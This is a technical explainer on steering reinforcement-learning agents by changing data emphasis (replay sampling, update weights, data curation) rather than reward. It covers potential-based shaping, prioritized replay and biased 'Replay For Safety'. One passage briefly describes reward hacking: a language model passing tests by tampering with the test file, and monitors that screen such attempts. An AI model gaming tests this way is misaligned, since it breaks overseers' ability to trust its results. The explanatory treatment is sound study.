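# Steering what an agent learns by changing data emphasis instead of its reward

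## Reward and emphasis: two ways to change what is learned

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. When the program learns the wrong thing, its designer usually changes the reward, for example by adding a penalty or a bonus, and trains it again. The designer can instead keep the reward the same and change which experiences count most in training, by replaying some more often, scaling up their effect or discarding some. Developers of language models do something similar when they decide which texts to train a model on and how many times to repeat them.

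The *emphasis* of an experience, a state or a document is its weight in training. Changing the emphasis leaves the stated goal unchanged, so it seems milder than changing the reward, but whether it is milder depends on how the agent learns.

### A robot, a battery and some cans

Sutton and Barto (2018) describe a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook. The program that decides what the robot does next is the *agent*. At each step, the agent receives a description of the situation, called the *state*, which here is only whether the battery is high or low. It then picks an *action*: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, if the battery is low, go home and recharge. Afterwards it receives a *reward*, a single number. Each can earns one point. If the battery runs flat during a search, the agent loses three points, somebody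 has to rescue the robot, and the robot resumes with a full battery.

The agent's aim is a high *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions. "Search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy, and so is a neural network that turns camera images into motor commands. A language model is also a policy, and its actions are the pieces of text it generates.

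Q-learning, one of the oldest methods for finding a good policy, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, which yields reward $r$ and next state $s'$, it moves that estimate a little (by a step size $\alpha$) toward what has just happened:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

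Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters $\theta$ of the policy $\pi_\theta$ directly, so that actions followed by a high return become more probable:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G\, \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Most implementations subtract a baseline from $G$, such as the average return. Sutton and Barto show that this leaves the expected update unchanged and can make individual updates much less noisy. When the baseline is the average return, an action with a positive but below-average return becomes less probable.

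### Where a designer can act

Both rules fit one general form. For a batch of experiences numbered $i$, the change in the parameters is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \sum_i w_i\, g_i$$

where $g_i$ is the learning signal (the bracket in Q-learning, or the return times the gradient in the policy-gradient rule) and $w_i$ is a weight, which the plain algorithms set to 1. The reward sits inside $g_i$. *Reward modification* means changing the number attached to an experience, for example by adding a penalty. A change of emphasis acts on $w_i$ and leaves the *stated reward*, the reward function as the designer wrote it down, alone. What the procedure in fact optimises, once reward, sampling and weights are taken together, is its *effective objective*.

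Changing the reward and changing the emphasis are not always mathematically distinct. In the plain policy-gradient rule, the weight multiplies the return, so doubling either has the same effect. In Q-learning, the reward is only one term in the error that the weight multiplies, and doubling the weight moves the estimate twice as fast toward the same target.

Designers can set an experience's weight by changing how often it is sampled or by multiplying its update. Many agents store past experiences in a *replay buffer* and draw training samples from it, and an experience drawn twice as often has twice the average weight. A multiplier can change the weight without changing the sampling. If experience $i$ is drawn with probability $p_i$ and the algorithm multiplies its update by $m_i$, its average weight is $p_i m_i$. Choosing $m_i$ in proportion to $1/p_i$ cancels the effect of uneven sampling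 and is called an *importance-sampling correction*. Prioritized replay, which favours experiences with large prediction errors, normally includes one. The term "emphasis" goes back to work on multipliers. Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015), in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning*, scaled a learner's updates differently from step to step, mainly to keep its estimates from growing without limit and secondarily to let a user mark some states as more interesting than others.

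A designer can also choose the states or tasks from which training begins. How often an agent visits each state depends partly on where its episodes start, so a robot that begins every training run with a low battery will also see more of what tends to follow a low battery. Unlike a change in the sampler, this choice changes which experiences the agent collects. Finally, the designer can delete experiences, which is the same as giving them a weight of zero.

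Language model training can emphasize some data more than other data even when there is no reward. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Each update raises the probability of whatever text came next, whether it is good or bad, much like a policy-gradient update in which every return equals 1. But a document that appears four times in the collection affects the parameters roughly four times as much as one that appears once, at least until the model has learned it and its effect shrinks. *Data curation*, which means choosing, removing or repeating texts in the training data, is therefore a way of setting emphasis.

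### States, attempts and chance outcomes

What a given weight does depends a good deal on what it is a weight between.

Emphasis can favour some states over others, as when the can-collecting robot gives low-battery situations ten times as much weight in training as high-battery ones. If the agent keeps a separate table entry for each state and action, uneven emphasis slows learning but doesn't change the final result. Q-learning still converges to the correct values, provided that every state–action pair continues to receive updates and the step sizes shrink suitably. (Deletion is the exception, since a pair with weight zero receives no updates.) Large problems need too many entries for a table, so they require *function approximation*, in which the agent estimates values or actions with shared parameters and learning about one state alters the estimates for others. Sutton and Barto point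 out that making one state's estimate more accurate then invariably makes others less accurate, so someone has to decide which states matter. Their example is a random walk over 1,000 states in which each block of 100 neighbouring states shares one estimate. In the leftmost block, the shared estimate ends up closer to the true value of state 100 than to that of state 1 because the walk visits state 100 more than three times as often, not because of the rewards.

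Developers can also change the emphasis among attempts at the same task. For example, a language model might write eight programs for one exercise, and the developer might leave two of them out of the update because they passed the tests by tampering with the test file. Such tampering is *reward hacking*, which means earning high reward through a flaw in the reward or its test, without doing the intended task. To catch it, developers use a *monitor*, a classifier or a second language model that flags training attempts showing an unwanted behaviour. They can then drop the flagged attempts, which is called *screening*. This changes the emphasis, and the model is neither rewarded nor punished for those attempts. Alternatively, developers can modify the reward by subtracting from it for the flagged attempts, which is called a *penalty* and trains the model against them.

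Finally, a designer can weight the chance outcomes of a single action, for instance by replaying the robot's flat-battery rescues more often than they happen. Suppose a search on low battery brings in two cans four times in five and otherwise ends in a rescue. Each can earns 1 point, and a rescue carries a penalty of 3. The average immediate reward for searching is $0.8 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 3 = 1.0$, which is better than waiting if waiting brings in half a can. If the agent instead learns from rescues as often as successes, the average becomes $0.5 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 3 = -0.5$, and searching looks worse than waiting. Sampling outcomes at their true rates but raising the rescue penalty from 3 points to 10.5 would give the same average.

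Even a table is affected, because the sampler has changed the average that the table entry is meant to hold. Oversampling rescues does not have exactly the same effect as a larger penalty, because a rescued robot comes back with a full battery. The oversampling therefore also makes a full battery look like a more likely result of searching. In *Replay For Safety*, Szlak and Shamir (2021) use this kind of bias to train cautious agents, and they note that the choice of memories changes both the rewards and the next states that the learner sees.

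### Reward changes that leave the best policy alone

Designers often change a reward only to speed up learning, without meaning to change the goal. Sutton and Barto's textbook describes a project that trained a simulated glider to soar on rising air. Rewarding the altitude gained by the end of each flight, the actual goal, did not work. Learning went best with a reward at every step that combined vertical wind speed and vertical wind acceleration. Such substitutes are risky. The textbook warns that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find ways to capture them and still lose the game.

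Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which rewards are safe to add. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on their result, gives an example of an unsafe one. A bicycle has to make three moves, each losing one point, before a final move that earns 100. To encourage progress, the designer adds three points for every move toward the goal. A forward move now earns two points and a backward move still loses one, so each trip forward and back nets one point, and the bicycle earns more by circling forever than by arriving. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) reported the same behavior in an agent learning to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for driving toward a goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

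The repair is to charge for going backward what the designer pays for going forward. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and add to each move from $s$ to $s'$ the bonus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the bicycle example there is no discounting, and the potential rises by three with each step toward the final move. A forward move gains three points, a backward move loses three, and a round trip costs two points again, exactly as it did before anyone added a bonus. The general argument is short. Along any path that starts in $s_0$, the discounted bonuses cancel one another except for the first term (assuming $\gamma < 1$ and bounded potentials):

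$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\,\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every policy's return from $s_0$ therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. This method is called *potential-based shaping*. Ng and his colleagues also proved the converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive constant or adding a constant to it, can make the learned policy suboptimal in some environment, unless one assumes more about that environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended the result to the full set of reward transformations that preserve optimal policies.

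The guarantee covers the best policy, not the time an agent takes to find it. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that, given the same experience, a Q-learner with shaping bonuses makes the same updates as one without them whose initial estimates are higher by $\Phi(s)$. The two also behave identically under nearly all the usual rules for choosing actions. A badly chosen potential can therefore still do harm, because an agent whose initial estimates are too low can take exponentially long to reach a goal for the first time. Many engineers do without the guarantee. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a case study of a running humanoid robot, most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler, direct bonuses that may change the optimal policy.

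Designers who do want a different policy may struggle to know whether a revised reward is better than the old one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a stand-in reward unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected return under the true reward. Leaving doubtful terms out may not make a reward unhackable. If the agent may use any policy, including randomised ones, two reward functions that rank policies differently can form an unhackable pair only when one of them is constant. This is because expected return is linear in how often a policy visits each state and action, so if two non-constant reward functions rank policies differently, some small change of policy will raise the expected return under one and lower it under the other. Useful unhackable pairs always exist when the agent has only finitely many policies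 to choose from.

That result gives designers a reason to look for ways to steer an agent without changing its reward, but it does not show that changing the emphasis is safer. Szlak and Shamir say their biased replay does not change the optimisation criterion. That is true of the stated reward, but the robot with oversampled rescues also has an unchanged stated reward, and it has stopped searching. So the first question in each case is whether the change of emphasis altered the effective objective, or only how fast the agent learns and where it makes errors.

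The second is whether an outsider, such as a regulator or an independent researcher, could detect the change. Someone who inspected only the robot's reward function would see a rescue penalty of three points, but not that rescues affect the robot's estimates as much as a penalty of 10.5 would. The reward function can also mislead in the other direction, because a potential-based bonus changes the reward without changing the best policy. To detect a change of emphasis, an outsider needs the sampler's settings, the multipliers, the starting states or a record of what the developer deleted.

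## Prioritized experience replay: a sampling rule that also changes the loss

An agent with a replay buffer usually samples its past experiences uniformly, so it replays uninformative experiences as often as instructive ones. In *Prioritized Experience Replay*, Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) proposed sampling the instructive ones more often. They wanted to speed up learning, not steer the agent toward different behaviour, but their sampling rule also changes the values the agent learns unless a correction cancels the effect.

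### Replaying the surprises

Schaul and colleagues motivate the method with a toy problem in which an agent walks along a row of states. In each state, one action moves it forward and the other ends the episode, and the only reward is a single point at the far end. With 16 states, a buffer that holds every possible run once contains about 131,000 transitions (single steps from one state to the next). Only one of them includes the reward, so uniform replay uses nearly all its updates on failed runs.

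Ideally the agent would replay whatever it could learn most from. That quantity is hard to compute, so Schaul and colleagues use a stand-in, the size of the *temporal-difference error*. This is the bracket in the Q-learning rule, written $\delta$ from here on, and it is large when a step turns out very differently from the current estimate. The learner computes this number anyway. But always replaying the transition with the largest error works badly. The buffer refreshes an error only when the agent replays that transition, so one that looked unsurprising at first may never come up again. Random rewards also produce large errors that no amount of learning removes, and repeating a handful of transitions invites overfitting. Schaul and colleagues therefore sample at random, drawing transition $i$ with probability

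$$p_i = \frac{|\delta_i|^{\alpha}}{\sum_k |\delta_k|^{\alpha}}$$

A small constant added to each error ensures that every transition can still be sampled. The exponent $\alpha$ is unrelated to the step size in the Q-learning rule, which is also written $\alpha$. Setting the exponent to 0 gives uniform sampling, and setting it to 1 makes the probability proportional to the error. "Prioritized Experience Replay" uses 0.6 for this version of the method, so a transition with ten times the error of another is sampled about four times as often.

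Schaul and colleagues acknowledged that prioritizing "changes the solution that the estimates will converge to". Their remedy is an importance-sampling correction, which multiplies each update by

$$m_i = \left(\frac{1}{N p_i}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $N$ is the number of transitions in the buffer. With $\beta = 1$ the correction cancels the uneven sampling completely, and with $\beta = 0$ it does nothing. They started $\beta$ at 0.4 and raised it to 1 by the end of training, on the hypothesis that a small bias matters little while the policy and the targets are still moving. Prioritizing can still help under full correction, because the agent then takes many small steps on a surprising transition instead of a few large ones, and large steps can disrupt a neural network.

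"Prioritized Experience Replay" tested the method on Atari games with DQN, an agent that uses a neural network to learn Q-values from the screen. The median score over 49 games rose from 48% to 106%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human scores 100%, and scores improved in 41 of the games. This early version lowered $\alpha$ to zero during training instead of using an importance-sampling correction. When added to a stronger agent, Double DQN, the version with the correction raised the median over 57 games from 111% to 128% and made learning about twice as fast.

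A side experiment on recognising handwritten digits shows more plainly that uneven sampling can change what a network is good at. Schaul and colleagues removed 99% of the training examples of the digits 0 to 4 but kept the test set balanced. Sampling by error, without correction, beat uniform sampling and came close to a network trained with the errors on the rare digits multiplied by 100.

### The loss that the sampler implies

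A *loss* is the function of the error that training tries to minimise. Its shape determines where an estimate settles, which is the mean of the targets for squared error and the median for absolute error. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020) proved in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay* that changing the sampler is equivalent, on average, to changing the loss.

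Suppose the sampler draws transition $i$ in proportion to a priority $u_i$, and let $\lambda$ be the average priority in the buffer. Training on a loss $L_2$ with this sampler has the same expected gradient as training on another loss $L_1$ with uniform sampling, provided that for every transition

$$\nabla L_1(\delta_i) = \frac{u_i}{\lambda}\,\nabla L_2(\delta_i)$$

The proof takes one line. Average the right-hand side uniformly over the $N$ transitions and use the fact that $N\lambda$ is the sum of all priorities:

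$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{u_i}{\lambda}\,\nabla L_2(\delta_i) = \sum_i \frac{u_i}{\sum_k u_k}\,\nabla L_2(\delta_i)$$

The result is the average gradient of $L_2$ under the uneven sampler.

In the simplest case, sampling transitions in proportion to $|\delta|$ gives the absolute loss the same expected gradient, up to a constant, as the squared loss under uniform sampling. The gradient of $\tfrac12\delta^2$ is $\delta$, which grows with the error, while the gradient of $|\delta|$ is only the sign of $\delta$, which has the same size for every error. Sampling in proportion to $|\delta|$ weights each transition's gradient by $|\delta|$, and $|\delta|$ times the sign of $\delta$ is $\delta$. Changing only the sampler therefore makes the absolute loss lead to the mean instead of the median.

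Prioritized replay adds two exponents to this calculation. Take the loss $\tfrac{1}{\tau}|\delta|^{\tau}$, where $\tau = 2$ is squared error and $\tau = 1$ is absolute error. Its gradient has size $|\delta|^{\tau-1}$. The sampler contributes a factor of $|\delta|^{\alpha}$ and the correction a factor of $|\delta|^{-\alpha\beta}$. Multiplied together, they give

$$|\delta|^{\tau + \alpha - \alpha\beta - 1}$$

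which is, up to a constant, the gradient of the loss $|\delta|^{\tau+\alpha-\alpha\beta}$ under uniform sampling. With squared error the new exponent is above 2 whenever the agent prioritizes and $\beta$ is below 1, and outliers then count for more than they do in a mean.

### How far an estimate can move

The following example is not in Fujimoto and colleagues' paper, but it applies their formula. Suppose an action leads to a target of 0 nine times in ten and a target of 10 one time in ten, so that its true average value is 1. The agent uses squared error with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.4$. The exponent is $2 + 0.6 - 0.24 = 2.36$, and the estimate $q$ settles where the pushes from the two targets balance:

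$$0.9\,q^{1.36} = 0.1\,(10-q)^{1.36}$$

$$\frac{10-q}{q} = 9^{1/1.36} \approx 5.03, \qquad q \approx 1.66$$

With $\beta = 1$, the exponent falls back to 2, the ratio becomes 9, and the estimate returns to the mean of 1. With no correction, the estimate would be about 2.02.

With an estimate of 1.66, the agent values the action as if the good outcome happened 16.6% of the time instead of 10%. A designer who kept uniform sampling could get the same estimate by raising the target of 10 to 16.6. If another action reliably returned 1.3, an agent would choose the gamble under prioritized replay but the reliable action under uniform replay. As with the robot's oversampled rescues, prioritized replay changes how often the agent trains on different chance outcomes of the same action, so the estimate is distorted even when the agent stores its values in a table.

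The rare outcome determines the direction of this shift. If that outcome were a loss of 10, the estimate would be −1.66 and the agent would become too cautious about the gamble. In Szlak and Shamir's biased replay, by contrast, the designer chooses the direction.

The loss matters as much as the exponents. DQN normally uses the *Huber loss*, which is squared for errors up to 1 and absolute beyond that. In the same example, Huber loss with uniform sampling gives an estimate of about 0.11, far below the mean, because the gradient from the rare target of 10 no longer grows with its distance from the estimate. Prioritizing with the same two exponents raises the estimate to about 0.36, which is closer to the mean. Fully correcting for the uneven sampling, by setting $\beta$ to 1, would undo this improvement, because it restores whatever the loss gives under uniform sampling, and that is the mean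 only for squared error. An outsider would therefore need to know the loss as well as the sampler's settings.

### Replacing the sampler with a loss

If the sampler mattered only through its expected gradient, a designer could replace it with uniform sampling and a different loss. To try this, Fujimoto and colleagues first built LAP, a corrected form of prioritized replay that uses the Huber loss, samples all transitions with small errors at the same rate, and needs no importance-sampling correction. They then derived PAL, a loss that, with uniform sampling, has the same expected gradient as LAP.

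They added each method to TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control that uses squared error, and trained each version on five bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The scores are averages over ten training runs.

| Task | TD3, uniform sampling | With original prioritized replay | With LAP | With PAL (uniform sampling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 13,571 | 13,928 | 14,837 | 15,012 |
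| Hopper | 3,393 | 3,276 | 3,247 | 3,129 |
| Walker2d | 4,692 | 4,719 | 5,231 | 5,219 |
| Ant | 6,470 | 6,279 | 6,913 | 6,476 |
| Humanoid | 6,438 | 5,629 | 7,856 | 8,266 |

Fujimoto and colleagues found no meaningful difference between LAP and PAL on any of the tasks. The uneven sampling in LAP was therefore unnecessary here, and the gain on Humanoid came from the changed loss. The original prioritized replay gave no benefit and did worse than plain TD3 on Humanoid, which fits the prediction that combining prioritized sampling with squared error overweights outliers.

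On ten Atari games, the swap did hurt performance. LAP beat the original prioritized replay on nine of them, with a mean gain of 53%, but PAL scored below the original on six. LAP and PAL have the same expected gradient, so the difference must come from something else, possibly noise in the gradient. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, among all pairs of sampler and loss with a given expected gradient, the variance is lowest when the loss is absolute error and transitions are sampled by gradient size. They also point out that some Atari games have rare rewards or long delays, which make it more important to find the right transition quickly. The equivalence theorem identifies the objective that a sampler implies, but two agents with the same objective can still learn at different speeds and end training with different scores.

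### Later tests

The large gains on Atari have not carried over reliably to other problems. In *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024) tested prioritized replay on a chain of 50 states with one reward at the end, which ought to suit it. When the agent only had to predict values and kept them in a table, all three prioritized methods learned faster than uniform replay. With a neural network, the simplest method, which had no correction, made the errors rise sharply early in training. Panahi and colleagues suspect that the agent replayed the rewarded transition so often that the network also overestimated neighbouring states, which created new errors to replay. When the agent also had to choose actions, no prioritized method consistently beat uniform replay, either on the chain or on four classic control problems with 100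 runs each. *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) also found no gain in accuracy in a small pole-balancing test, where training took about two minutes with prioritized replay and 20 seconds without it.

Since 2025 several groups have applied the idea to reinforcement learning for language models. The model writes several attempts at a problem, an automatic checker scores them, and the update makes the better attempts more probable. Most systems then throw the attempts away, although producing them takes much of the computing time. The simplest way to reuse them is to keep the successes. *RLEP* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) mixed stored correct solutions into each update and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a 2025 mathematics competition from 19.8% to 22.3%.

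Copying the Atari method more directly can hurt performance. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, set each attempt's priority by the size of its reward, because their training method has no value estimates and so no temporal-difference errors. This scored below training without replay on all seven of their main tasks, though only very slightly on one. On a task of answering questions with a search engine, it lowered the peak success rate from 0.51 to 0.34. Their explanation is that priorities go stale, because a language model changes so quickly that informative attempts soon stop being informative. When they made priorities shrink exponentially with age, the peak rose to 0.74. In a separate test on a grid-navigation game, adding an importance-sampling correction barely changed the peak but prevented a late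 decline.

Prioritized replay can also apply to whole problems. Fatemi (2026), in *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training*, favours problems that the model solves about half the time, because a problem whose attempts all succeed or all fail produces no update. In a 250-step run, this beat uniform sampling almost throughout. However, more than 600 of the 1,000 problems were never sampled, and the gains levelled off in brief extensions of the run.

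Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, deliberately leave out the importance-sampling correction. Their sampler favors attempts whose scores differ most from the average for the same problem. If one attempt in eight is correct, its score differs from the average seven times as much as each failure's does, and at their setting of $\alpha = 0.5$ the sampler draws it about 2.6 times as often as each failure. They call this reweighting the purpose of the buffer and acknowledge that their update no longer follows the original objective. A full correction would be equivalent, on average, to drawing uniformly from the buffer. In a single-run comparison on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, uniform draws from the same buffer lowered accuracy from 16.6% to 16.2%.

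Across five mathematics benchmarks, the method gained between 0.6 and 1.7 percentage points over training without replay. The largest gain, on a 4-billion-parameter model, was smaller than the spread between training runs, and a single run with 8 billion parameters showed no gain. Compared with training without replay, the sampler also made correct answers 23 to 34% longer relative to incorrect ones, although the reward depended only on whether the answer was right. Yoo and colleagues conjecture that replay reinforces the rare correct solutions to hard problems, which tend to be long.

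## Replay For Safety: cautious behaviour from biased memories

Yoo and colleagues accept a sampling bias because it helps their models learn, whereas Szlak and Shamir deliberately introduce one to make an agent cautious. They present their work as the first to bias replay in order to change what kind of policy the agent learns, while earlier samplers were designed to reach the best policy sooner.

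That claim is fair for replay buffers, but the broader idea is older. *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023) describes a 2015 method that makes an agent cautious by training it only on its worst episodes, and a 2019 method that makes an agent bold by training it only on its best. Psychologists have proposed a similar mechanism in people. *An association between prediction errors and risk-seeking* explains that if extreme experiences are more likely to enter memory, the values a person learns by replaying those memories will be biased too, but the paper favours a dopamine-based explanation of its own data.

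### How biased memories change the problem

The agent uses ordinary Q-learning with a separate table entry for each state and action. At each time step, with probability $v$, it draws a stored transition and updates its table as though that transition had just happened. Otherwise it acts in the world, learns from the result and stores the new transition.

Some of an action's updates therefore come from real steps and some from memory. Suppose the agent spends a share $d$ of its real steps taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the sampler devotes a share $q$ of its replays to the same pair. The fraction of that pair's updates that come from memory is

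$$m = \frac{v\,q}{(1-v)\,d + v\,q}$$

Let $P(s',r \mid s,a)$ be the true probability that the action leads to state $s'$ and reward $r$, and let $\mu(s',r \mid s,a)$ be the probability that the sampler picks that outcome when it replays the action. The learner then trains on the mixture

$$\tilde P = (1-m)\,P + m\,\mu$$

Szlak and Shamir's convergence result assumes the usual conditions for Q-learning and also that the mix of outcomes used to update each state-action pair converges. Under these conditions, the Q-table converges to the optimal values for an environment with transition probabilities $\tilde P$ instead of $P$.

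If the sampler picks evenly among the memories of a state-action pair, $\mu$ approaches $P$ and the solution doesn't change, so the sampler has to favour some outcomes of an action over others.

Szlak and Shamir's sampler favours actions whose outcomes have a high variance, and among the memories of such an action it favours the worst ones. But variance is an imperfect measure of danger. An action that gives a reward of +100 with probability 0.6 and −100 otherwise has a variance of 9,600. An action that loses 100 points once in a hundred tries and nothing the rest of the time has a variance of only 99, so the sampler replays it less, even though a rare disaster may be what the designer is worried about. An action that gains 100 points once in a hundred tries and nothing otherwise also has a variance of 99. The sampler would favour the memories of getting nothing, which makes the agent too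 pessimistic about a harmless action.

### Two small grids

Szlak and Shamir tested the method in two grid worlds. In the first, an ordinary step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives +150. Each step on the risky path gives +100 with probability 0.6 or −100 with probability 0.4. The average is +20, so an agent that maximises expected return should take the risky path. In the second grid, the agent walks near a cliff and its actions fail 10% of the time, so the edge is dangerous even for an agent that always chooses well.

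Replay For Safety set $v$ to 0.5, so that about half of all updates came from memory, and trained for 50,000 episodes. The sampling parameter $\beta$, which is unrelated to the correction exponent in prioritized replay, was 5. With these settings, biased replay led to safe policies.

The cliff example shows how biased replay can alter the apparent dynamics as well as the rewards. Suppose the short route passes ten squares along the edge and every failed step there ends in a fall. The true chance of getting past is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. If 9% of the updates for each edge step are set aside for replaying a fall and the rest are sampled as usual, the apparent failure rate rises from 10% to about 18%, and the apparent chance of getting past drops to about 14%. The detour then looks much better, even though the penalty for falling hasn't changed.

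Szlak and Shamir report failures by rival methods on these tasks. One rival, which weights good and bad surprises differently, trained for 500,000 episodes, ten times as many as biased replay. The evidence for all the methods consists mainly of drawings of the learned policies. These show which way the agent would go, but not how often it falls, how much return it gives up or how much the results vary between training runs.

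### How much replay it takes to reject the gamble

In the first grid, suppose that a share $m$ of a risky step's updates replay its −100 outcome and the rest are real. The average reward that the agent learns for the step is

$$(1-m)\times 20 + m\times(-100) = 20 - 120m$$

An ordinary step is worth −1, and the risky step is worth less than that once $m$ exceeds $21/120 = 0.175$. A little more than one bad memory for every five real steps is therefore enough to make the gamble unattractive. The length of the safe route hardly matters, because each ordinary step loses only 1. If avoiding each risky step takes one extra ordinary step, the threshold rises only to about 0.183 (ignoring discounting).

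The designer doesn't set $m$ directly, however. With $k$ equally risky actions in the grid, each gets about $1/k$ of the replays. Szlak and Shamir's calculation sets the chance of visiting the action, $d$, to 1. With $v = 0.5$, the formula for $m$ then reduces to $1/(k+1)$:

| Equally risky actions | Share of updates replaying the bad outcome | Average reward the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −40 |
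| 2 | 0.33 | −20 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −10 |
| 4 | 0.20 | −4 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.09 | +9 |

By this calculation, the agent rejects a gamble when the grid has four risky actions. It would accept the same gamble if a fifth were added elsewhere, because each risky action would then get a smaller share of the replays.

Setting $d$ to 1 understates the effect, because no agent spends all its steps on one action. Without that simplification, $m$ is $1/(1+kd)$. If ten risky actions each take up a tenth of the agent's steps, $m$ is 0.5 for all of them, and each looks as though it loses 40 points. With ten risky actions, an action's $m$ drops below 0.175 only if that action takes up more than 47% of the agent's real steps.

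The dependence on $d$ also means that an agent's existing habits affect how it values an action. As an agent begins to avoid an action, it gets less real experience of it while the replays continue, so it comes to judge the action almost entirely by its worst outcome. With four risky actions, each taking up 1% of the agent's steps, $m$ reaches 0.96 and the gamble appears to lose about 95 points. An agent that takes the action constantly judges it more nearly by its average, so in principle the same settings can sustain either habit. With ten risky actions, an agent that spends half its steps on one of them values it at 0 and has reason to continue, while an agent that spends 1% of its steps there values it at −89 and has reason to stay away.

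### Whether the criterion is unchanged

Szlak and Shamir claim that the optimality criterion is unmodified, which is true in the sense that the agent still maximises expected discounted reward. But the expectation is now over $\tilde P$, and a policy that is optimal under $\tilde P$ can perform poorly under $P$. The previous section's equivalence between samplers and losses similarly implies that an unchanged formula can have a different solution once the sampling changes.

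In the first grid, the change is equivalent to a new reward function. If both outcomes of the gamble lead to the same next state, replay alters only the average reward. Sampling outcomes at their true rates and raising the loss from 100 to $100 + 300m$ points would produce the same values. The loss would be 152.5 points at the threshold of $m = 0.175$ and 250 points at $m = 0.5$.

On the cliff, replay also changes where the agent seems to end up, so the natural description is a new reward function together with new dynamics. Even so, some reward function would give the same result in the real world. Let $\tilde r(s,a)$ be the average reward under $\tilde P$, and let $\tilde V(s')$ be the value that the agent learns for state $s'$. Training without bias on the reward

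$$R'(s,a) = \tilde r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[\tilde P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\big]\,\tilde V(s')$$

leads to exactly the same table and the same policy. The added term charges the agent in advance for the worse next states that biased replay would have led it to expect. The catch is that $R'$ contains $\tilde V$, which is the solution of the biased problem. A designer could write this reward down only after working out what the agent would learn from the biased memories.

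So biased replay changes the effective objective, even though the criterion the designer writes down stays the same. It is still convenient, because the designer can ask for caution without working out a suitable penalty for each danger. But the designer can't tell from $v$ and $\beta$ how cautious the agent will be.

### Writing the caution down

Other methods make the attitude to risk explicit. *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Heger, 1994) replaces the average with the worst case, using a version of Q-learning that minimises the worst possible total cost. This would reject the ±100 gamble at any odds. It suits the cliff less well, because if any action can fail, the move into the goal can fail every time, so in the worst case the agent never arrives. Biased replay is less extreme as long as $m$ stays well below 1, because real successes still count.

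Geibel and Wysotzki, in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, defined risk as the probability of entering an error state, such as the bottom of the cliff. The user sets a limit on that probability, and the learner looks for a good policy within it. A limit such as "fall at most once in twenty trips" can be tested directly, but translating it into a setting of $v$ or $\beta$ takes further calculation.

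A third approach is exponential utility, which gives bad outcomes disproportionate weight. *Beyond Expectation* (2026) implements it with an update that multiplies each reward by a risk parameter and adds the log-probability of the next state under a learned dynamics model. Setting the parameter to zero gives the ordinary, risk-neutral update.

The closest relative of biased replay is the rival that had 500,000 episodes, which Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed in 2002. Their agent multiplies positive temporal-difference errors by $1-\kappa$ and negative ones by $1+\kappa$, with $\kappa$ between −1 and 1. When $\kappa$ is positive, disappointments move the estimate further than pleasant surprises do. For the risky step, the estimate $q$ settles where the two pushes balance:

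$$0.6\,(1-\kappa)(100-q) = 0.4\,(1+\kappa)(100+q)$$

Setting $q = -1$ gives $\kappa \approx 0.21$, so the method can be cautious enough to reject the gamble. If it failed to reject the gamble in an experiment, the cause would have to be the setting of $\kappa$ or how the agent learned, not the objective.

This method also changes emphasis, using a multiplier instead of a sampler, yet researchers have treated it as a change of objective. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, generalised it by passing the temporal-difference error through a utility function. They proved that the learner converges to the solution of a risk-sensitive decision problem. They describe the effect as a transformation of both the rewards and the transition probabilities, and biased replay also transforms both.

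The following settings would make a single ±100 step worth exactly −1. The figure for $\kappa$ comes from the equation above, and the others follow in the same way from the methods' definitions. *Conditional value at risk* is the average over the worst outcomes, up to a chosen fraction of all outcomes.

| Method | What the designer chooses | Setting at which the gamble is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|
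| Biased replay | Share of updates that replay the loss (indirectly, through $v$ and the sampler) | 0.175 |
| Asymmetric errors | $\kappa$ | 0.21 |
| Conditional value at risk | Fraction of worst outcomes to average | 79% |
| Exponential utility | Exponent applied to each point of reward | −0.0043 |
| Reward modification | Size of the loss | 152.5 instead of 100 |

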